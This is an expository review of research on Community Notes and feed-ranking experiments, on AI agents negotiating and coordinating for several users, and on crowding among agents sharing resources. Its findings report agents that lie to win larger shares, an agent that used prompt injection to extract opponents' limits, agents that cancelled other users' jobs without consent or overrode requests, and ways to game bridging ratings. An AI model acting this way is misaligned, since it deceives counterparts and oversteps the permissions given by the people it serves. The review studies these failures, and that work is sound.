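Some of the hidden notes are poor, but many are not. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes about election misinformation never appeared. Agreement is easier to reach on less political subjects, so the system adds least where opposing groups have the fewest facts in common. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4 per cent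 of those about elections and 6.7 per cent of those about immigration.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, but a post on X typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate and effective. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. In another study, 97 per cent of the notes examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

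Lowering the threshold would let X show more notes, but with weaker evidence that both sides find them useful. X has instead tried to increase the supply of good notes by letting ordinary users request notes on posts. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 98,685 English-language posts that each received at least five requests. Just over half got a note, but they estimate that requests prompted notes in only about 12 per cent of cases. Those notes were more helpful and less polarised than others, partly because experienced writers picked the more misleading posts.

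In some languages, the main problem is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings and the median note overall had 37. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, the Greek rate rose to 11.68 per cent. They recommend recruiting more raters instead of lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold would make it easier for a coordinated group to manipulate a small community.

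### More than one kind of disagreement

The model places everyone on a single line, but two people with the same politics may disagree about whether to trust health agencies, official statistics or mainstream news. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a second factor would describe raters better. They hid 2 per cent of 55.7 million ratings, fitted the model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones.

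| Factors for each rater and note | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second factor clearly improved the predictions, but the third barely did. To check whether the second factor merely reflected certain topics, the researchers estimated raters' positions without using notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on these two subjects.

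They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions. This is plausible, since notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it, but they did not measure trust directly. Part of the factor may instead reflect differences between regions or languages.

Notes that provoke this second kind of disagreement are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it.

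Adding a second factor would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. Some may be less helpful. But a model with one factor can't distinguish a note that everyone finds mediocre from one that people who trust institutions find useful and others reject. With a second factor, X would still have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would block more notes, or accept it across either one, which would let more through. According to its documentation, X uses one factor to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern) and expects to add more as the data grow.

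### Raters with too much influence

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20 per cent of volunteer raters supply about 80 per cent of ratings. The most active raters are also more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active of roughly 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes lost their published status.

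That is 3 per cent of the published notes, a large effect for ten people. However, removing that many ratings from any group of raters would affect borderline notes, and other volunteers might have supplied the missing ratings. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can rate, or giving very active raters less weight. Either change would reduce these raters' influence, but a limit would also reduce the number of ratings, and most notes already have too few.

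Coordinated groups could also cheat a bridging system, although this is harder than cheating a majority vote because extra accounts on one side add little. Selvam and colleagues show that a group could make its accounts look like people who usually disagree, then have them all support the same note. They estimate that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

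This estimate applies only to the core model. X's full system also looks for accounts that rate together, and it can hold back a promising note until more ratings arrive. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, have added defences to X's algorithm in response to their findings. X publishes its code and ratings, which allowed the researchers to study the weakness in detail but also gives manipulators information they could use.

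### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. A year later, the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86 per cent, according to Miller and colleagues. Their team built the most prolific AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters approved, but its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings.

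The Community Writer saves raters' time by being selective. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, two others research and draft notes, and several filters reject weak drafts. If a note's early ratings are poor, the Community Writer deletes it, sometimes after only three. X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit a day, based on the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer that scores 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20 per cent can submit 500.

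AI and human writers often cover different posts. Among posts with an approved note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people.

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes received higher ratings on average, but the difference on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

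Despite their better ratings, only 13 per cent of the AI notes were published, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Because they had fewer ratings, regularisation lowered their scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18.

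These figures measure approval rather than accuracy. The Community Writer learns from notes that people found helpful, so its notes could come to sound fairer without becoming more reliable. Human raters may catch its mistakes, but an error that both sides find convincing would pass the bridging test.

### Changing the whole feed

Community Notes adds context to some posts but does not rearrange the feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether new ranking algorithms could reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or to one of five algorithms:

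- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
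- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to each person's interests.

Only Diverse Approval selected posts by bridging in the sense used here. But it relied on a model's predictions of what each side would like, and the researchers did not systematically check these against real people's ratings.

The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes. Six concerned politics and well-being: hostility towards the other party, empathy with it, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, knowledge of the news, and mental health. The other four were negative emotions, meaningful connections on the platforms, other experiences there, and time spent on them. The researchers later combined the measures of connections and other experiences. They report significant changes in political hostility, user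 experience and active time.

Political hostility, which Stray and colleagues call affective polarisation, fell by 0.027 standard deviations across the five algorithms (p < .05). One part of this measure asked people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The average gap between the two parties was about 40 points, and the algorithms narrowed it by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. However, the change in the gap was less certain than the change in the overall measure and did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p < .1).

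User experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations (p < .01) on an index of whether people reported making meaningful connections, learning something useful, having a negative experience or seeing something they considered bad for the world.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
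| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

*\* Significant at p < .05. SD = standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation, a worse experience or less time.*

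Stray and colleagues report that, across all five algorithms, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But these figures nearly match their figures for the two Uprank algorithms alone, and a simple average of the five gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X. The results for each algorithm are therefore a safer guide.

### Did users, platforms and the public all gain?

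The public may have gained slightly from lower polarisation. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, also rose, but empathy and support for violence did not change significantly. Users did not clearly gain, since their mental health did not change significantly and some had worse experiences. Add News reduced polarisation the most, but it also harmed user experience the most and did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

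Some of the algorithms increased the time users spent on X, which suggests that its existing feed was not the best possible for the business. Most of the algorithms reduced the time users spent on Facebook. Time spent is only a rough guide to revenue, and an even rougher one to whether users are better off.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic came closest to benefiting everyone. It reduced polarisation without significantly worsening user experience, and it added about half a minute a day on X, where participants averaged about three minutes. But it reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit, so those companies would have a reason to refuse it. The surveys measured polarisation after people had used a mixture of the platforms, so they can't show that changing X alone would have had the same benefit.

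Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to bridging, had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time on X by half a minute a day. This is weak evidence against bridging in general, because the algorithm used predicted approval and replaced posts regardless of whom each person followed. But it shows that selecting posts both sides are expected to like is not enough to improve how they feel about each other.

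Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their extension did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Writers also had no reason to post differently, because nearly everyone's feed stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might write more for both sides, or they might learn which phrases rank higher.

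## What happens when each person has their own AI agent?

A platform's ranking algorithm serves all its users at once, while a personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user in dealings with others. A personal agent might haggle over the price of a bike, book an appointment or reserve time on a shared computer. Instead of each having an agent, users could share a coordinator, which is one AI system that acts for all of them.

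A personal agent can be loyal to its user, keeping their secrets and refusing deals that are bad for them, but it has information only about that user's needs and whatever the other agents reveal. A coordinator shared by everyone can compare all their needs and find, for example, that one person's work could wait until Friday. However, its users have to trust it with that information, and if two of them want the same thing, it has to refuse one of them.

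Keeping information private can also make it harder to treat people fairly. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a private calendar and had the agents schedule a series of meetings by messaging each other, with the aim of keeping the total disruption to existing plans low. Agents that stayed silent to protect their users' privacy sometimes withheld information the others needed to share that disruption fairly. However, the number of messages a group exchanged did not predict how well it did.

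### A market run by agents

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested personal AI agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told Claude, the company's AI model, what they would sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them.

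The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

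Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. However, the agents had little information to work with because the interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare what different agents got for the same item. Opus agents earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Some of those extra deals may have taken deals away from people with Haiku, since an item can sell only once. The researchers caution that Opus agents may have picked better opportunities, which would exaggerate the effect on prices.

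Users' instructions to their agents mattered less. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more items or pay significantly less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price would nearly cancel, raising it by only about 23 cents. Each user has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, but much of the bargaining advantage disappears when everyone has one. Upgrading everyone would benefit the group only if stronger agents also found deals that weaker ones missed.

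### Gaining less without noticing

In Project Deal, a Haiku agent sold one person's broken folding bike for $38. In another market, an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |

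Both people gain whether the price is $38 or $65, so both deals are positive-sum. A seller who gets $38 knows this is more than the $30 they would have accepted, but not that the buyer would have paid $80 or that another agent would have got $65. A user can decide whether to accept a deal by comparing it with the disagreement point, but can't learn from that comparison how much of the joint gains went to the other side.

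The post-experiment survey fits this explanation. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

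The survey was too small to be conclusive. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance (p = .35), but it is also compatible with a real preference for Opus. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could still produce an average fairness score near 4. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so the market was friendlier than most.

Simulated markets show a similar advantage for stronger agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and made higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than when the agents were equally capable.

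A weak agent can also leave its user worse off than if it had made no deal. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports an experiment on supply contracts. In one version, one side accepted a loss in 22.4 per cent of deals among the weakest group of models, compared with 0.6 per cent among mid-range models and none among the strongest. A trade between agents is therefore sure to benefit both users only if each agent recognises and refuses deals that are worse for its user than no deal.

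### Which agents create joint gains?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held to find out what makes an AI agent negotiate well. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent bargained with every other over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job contract. With the chair, any gain for one side was a loss for the other, while the contracts covered several issues on which the parties could trade concessions.

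GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and trying to understand the other side's needs, and dominance meant pressing firmly for one's own. An agent could have both traits or neither.

Warmer agents created more joint value in the contract negotiations, earned more points and left their counterparts more satisfied. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones and did not create significantly more joint value. Their overall advantage came from reaching deals more often. For example, an agent that earns 40 points in nine out of ten negotiations and nothing in the other would average 36, while one that earns 50 points in six and nothing in the other four would average 30.

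More dominant agents claimed a larger share when they bargained over the chair. They also had longer conversations, which were more likely to end without a deal.

These are correlations, because nobody assigned the traits at random. People who write warm instructions may also write better instructions in other ways. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

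Two of the best agents used very different methods. One relied on prompt injection, which means sending a message that another model will treat as an instruction. It got its opponents to reveal what they were willing to offer, then held out for those terms. This agent was among the best at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for how satisfied its counterparts were. The other worked through its goals and the counterpart's likely priorities before negotiating, and kept this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the top 1 per cent for joint value and came second for counterparts' satisfaction. (The ratings of satisfaction came from the AI counterparts, and a check against human ratings found a correlation of .58.)

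The competition compared agents only with each other. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used exercises from business-school courses to compare models with trained students as well. They measure separately how much value a deal creates and who gets it. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two parties' gains above their disagreement points, then

efficiency = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / (the largest joint gains possible)

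party 1's share = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

Selling the folding bike for $38 is fully efficient, but the seller's share is only 16 per cent. In the dispute over a refund and a review, splitting both issues evenly gives each side a 50 per cent share but achieves only half the possible joint gains.

In a negotiation exercise about a job offer with several issues, 23 pairs of MBA students achieved an average efficiency of 87 per cent. The researchers had copies of a single model negotiate the same case, sometimes with two planning aids. One tracked what the other side seemed to want, and the second set goals and tactics for each round.

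| Negotiators | Efficiency without aids | Efficiency with aids |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 87% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 96%* | 97%* |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96%* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80%* | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75%* | 86% |

*\* Significantly different from the students.*

Without the aids, several models left more value unclaimed than the students did, but no model did significantly worse than the students when given the aids. Helping an agent consider the other side's priorities can therefore benefit both users, although copies of one model may understand each other more easily than agents from different companies would.

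Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3 per cent of the joint gains on average. It was always the buyer, which may explain part of its lead. The students also negotiated a job offer with several issues, just after being coached on how to trade between issues. There they got 53.8 per cent, which was not significantly different from half.

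When different models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get more of the joint gains. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains for the agent that lied more. Negotiating over price alone seemed to encourage deception. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 46.8 per cent in price-only negotiations, compared with 6.4 per cent in those with several issues. Customers who choose the agents that win the most money may reward dishonesty.

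### Many agents, one budget

With more than two users, agents also have to agree on whose needs come first. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 scenarios across four settings, using up to five models in each. They compared a coordinator with two teams of personal agents, one whose members could message each other and one whose members could not. They are turning 74 of the scenarios into a public benchmark called MAMUBench.

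In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. In one scenario, four researchers want a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| User | Work | Tokens needed | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Evidence for a launch decision on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | Needed for a paper, but the later ones add less |
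| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | He can drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A two-stage project | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

Every job starts automatically. If no agent cancels any, the budget runs out after about five hours, before any job finishes. Running all of Nadia's tests and half of Viktor's experiments would use 99 million tokens, but somebody has to cancel the rest.

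The researchers scored each group by the value of its finished work, as a percentage of the best possible plan. These are the averages over the scenarios in this setting:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped, but the team still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. One possible reason is that many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Larger teams also wasted more tokens on jobs that never finished. A statistical analysis linked both problems to lower scores but could not prove that they caused them.

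Other agents acted too freely. The system let anyone cancel anyone's jobs, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the interference at least reduced the workload. This helped the group, but a user could find that a stranger's agent had cancelled their work.

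In a second setting with the same basic problem, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but the shared test machines couldn't check every fix in time. The Opus 5 team delivered 81 per cent of the best possible value, and the Opus 5 coordinator delivered 92 per cent. The coordinator handled the fixes almost exactly in order of value, while the teams often handled them in an order that had little to do with value.

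### A full clinic and a shared dinner

The clinic scenarios tested whether agents would act on information from another agent's user. Urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments, and each caller gets a personal agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a patient with a routine appointment to another time. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one.

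In half the scenarios, patients give all the relevant facts in one call, while in the other half the facts are spread across several calls. For example, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls only to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic. The clinic's rules require a blood test on the day someone on warfarin starts a medicine that interacts with it, so Dennis needs an appointment today, but neither caller asks for one.

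| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

The gap was small for three of the models when each patient gave all the facts at once, but large for every model except Qwen when the facts were scattered. This setting also favors the coordinator, because the researchers screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them.

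Missing information was only part of the problem. Among the patients with scattered facts whom the Opus 5 team failed, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. Opus 5 agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a substitute, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care. Being able to send messages did not help most of the teams. The silent Opus 5 team even did better than the one that could talk, by 81 to 70 per cent on the runs that both completed. (Silent agents could still read shared notes on each patient.)

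In the last setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip, and the researchers checked whether the final order respected one user's request. Darius, who has coeliac disease, wants two plain gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues can spend more of the $92 budget on their own meals. If the agents do as he asks, the order comes to $91.90.

The coordinator respected such requests about twice as often as the team did. With Opus 5, the rates were 88 per cent for the coordinator and 44 per cent for the team. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing a dish someone had asked for or adding one they had declined. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to an AI judge that the researchers did not check against human judgements.

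Many orders went wrong because requests arrived too late. The other agents almost always sent their requests to the agent placing the order, but the messages arrived in time to affect the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

### What made the teams better

Each setting needed a different remedy. The table gives the results for Opus 5.

| Setting | Team | Coordinator | Change to the team | Team after the change |
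|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | A team lead who ranks jobs by value | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | A lead and agents who know the priority order and drop the last fix | 97% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | New booking instructions | 95.3% |
| Group orders | 44% | 88% | House rules about other people's items | 58% |

The clinic instructions told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day appointment, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. They raised the Sonnet 5 team's result from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent, above the Sonnet 5 coordinator's 74.2 per cent. But Paliskara and colleagues did not give the coordinators the same instructions, which might have improved their results too. The experiment shows that a team can overcome much of its disadvantage, but not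 whether it would beat a coordinator that was equally well instructed.

The comparison with the team leads has a similar weakness. The researchers told each lead to put the budget where it would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. Even so, teams of every size did better with a lead of any kind, which suggests that they had lacked someone responsible for deciding what to cut.

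For group orders, rules alone were not enough. The house rules told agents not to change another person's items without permission, but in 73 per cent of runs an Opus 5 agent still made a change that went against the request. A technical check worked better. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs and blocked agents from ordering until they had read all their messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated unchanged. When only a lead could place the order, 47 per cent succeeded, so having a lead helped little when the problem was an unread message.

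### What would make a coordinator trustworthy?

A coordinator is the natural choice where somebody already has the right to set priorities, as a laboratory or a clinic does. It suits a buyer and a seller less well, because each wants an agent that will bargain for them. A coordinator that set prices for several competing shops could also harm their customers, even if every shop gained. Rivals may do better with personal agents on a platform that enforces a few shared rules, such as preventing agents from cancelling each other's bookings. (Binding contracts between agents are another option.)

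Even people who work together can have good reasons to distrust a coordinator. If the four researchers split the token budget equally, each would get 25 million tokens, enough for Omar to finish 13 of his checks. Running only Nadia's and Viktor's work would produce more total value, but Omar would get nothing. That plan is not a Pareto improvement over an equal split, and Omar would be right to refuse it unless he got something in return, such as first claim on the next night's budget.

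Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express the coordinator's task as a formula. Among the actions that its rules allow, it should choose the one that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

where *U* is how good the result is for each user and *w* is the weight that user's interests receive. Somebody has to choose the weights, and this raises the old problem of comparing one person's points with another's. The researchers' own tests give more weight to senior staff, but they warn that a real system that did so could entrench existing inequalities of power. They recommend basing authority on explicit rules that people can inspect, such as who owns a resource or who has consented.

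The coordinator also needs honest information. The invented users in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios were honest, and Rosa volunteered that her project could wait. A real user who would lose her place by admitting this might call the project urgent instead. As with a mediator, limiting how many jobs each person can call urgent would discourage exaggeration.

Models do not yet reliably keep several users' secrets. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks that included releasing confidential information only to people with permission. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so rivals who kept asking might eventually learn something they shouldn't.

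This is difficult partly because developers build most models to serve one user. The standard chat format has a single user role, so a system with several users has to put all their messages into that role and label each with its author. When users gave conflicting instructions, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy in carrying out the right ones fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent. GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, still failed in about a fifth of cases.

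Yang and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check who may see what, because a model can be persuaded to ignore its instructions. They also recommend that the system keep records people can audit and let users contest its decisions. Rival users would also need to know who runs the coordinator, because an operator that earns more from one of them has a reason to favour that user.

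Personal agents could provide a further safeguard by checking whether a coordinator's proposed plan would be better for their user than no plan. Paliskara and colleagues tried something close to this when they gave some teams a lead that could only advise, while each user's agent kept its power to change jobs. The agents were instructed to follow the lead's decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether they would refuse a bad plan. But teams with an advisory lead did better than teams without a lead at every team size, so a coordinator may not need complete control to be useful.

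## Does giving every agent the same information help the group?

Teams of personal agents often failed because facts reached the right agent late or not at all. Giving every agent the same information could address this, for example through a clinic's shared notes on each patient or a platform's shared ratings. But when agents compete for something limited, such as a server or a road, the same information can lead them all to choose the same one. The group then does badly even though each agent's choice looks sensible.

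### Crowds and shortcuts

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar, based on El Farol in Santa Fe. The bar is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up, and people know past attendance but can't consult each other. A forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. In Arthur's simulations, people used different forecasting rules, and average attendance settled at 60. He left readers to consider what would happen if everyone used the same rules.

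Traffic has a similar problem. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes a town with two routes to work. Each route has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road whose time in hours equals the share of drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone's trip takes an hour and a half. Then the town opens an instant shortcut joining the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver now uses both narrow roads, and everyone's trip takes two hours. Nobody gains by going back, because the old routes now take two hours too.

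This result is called Braess's paradox, and it can happen without anyone building a road. If the shortcut already exists but nobody knows about it, a navigation app that tells everyone adds half an hour to every trip. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, prove that every road network outside a restrictive class has some travel times for which the drivers who receive extra information end up worse off. Few real networks belong to that class. But Roughgarden and Tardos prove that when delays rise in proportion to traffic, drivers who choose selfishly spend at most a third more time in total than under the best plan. The shortcut example reaches that limit.

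### Copies of one model think alike

Many personal agents run on the same few models, which makes crowding more likely. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city. They measured how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

| What earned a reward | Two people agreed | Two copies of a model agreed |
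|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching the other's answer | 31% | 72% |
| Differing from the other's answer | 4% | 27% |

Models are therefore better than people at making the same choice as each other and worse at making different ones. When rewarded for differing, they often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies of the same model still made the same choice about a quarter of the time. Pairing different models reduced agreement in all three conditions. Results varied widely among the models, which the researchers tested in November 2025. When differing earned the reward, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 per cent of the time and copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93 per cent of the time.

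Greater capability may not solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a limited resource. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided at random, with odds matched to its capacity, would have overloaded it 26 to 31 per cent of the time. Other features of the runs also varied, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

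Thinking alike helps a group when everyone benefits from doing the same thing. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model play six games and varied how many of the others' past choices each could see. Seeing more tended to help, or make no difference, in games where the group gained from agreeing or from sharing discoveries. It tended to hurt in games where agents gained from free-riding or lost from crowding. In a game where each agent could leave the others to contribute to a common good, the group did best when agents saw nobody else's choices.

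### A server that recovers before the report does

A group that shares changing resources has to notice when they change, act on the evidence, and spread its demand over what is available. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested these three steps separately. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could process six a round. The shared status report was always two rounds behind, so it still listed A as down after the recovery.

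To test whether agents would discover that A had recovered, the researchers fixed the first two rounds so that 12 agents were left when it did. With only the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, the agents never tried A in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word note explaining that A might recover led some agents to try it, but how many did depended on the layout of the report. When the report gave each server its own timestamp and other details, 58 per cent of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A. With a more compact report, only about 1 per cent did.

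To test whether agents act on evidence, the researchers had one agent succeed at A and showed the record of its success to the nine agents still waiting, who had one round left and had also read the note about recovery. The share choosing A rose from 18 to 86 per cent for Luna and from 25 to 100 per cent for Haiku, and both models missed fewer deadlines.

But A couldn't process nine jobs. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs they complete in the round is

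min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| All nine choose A | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Seven choose A and two choose B | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Each independently chooses A with probability 7/9 | About 7.4 on average |

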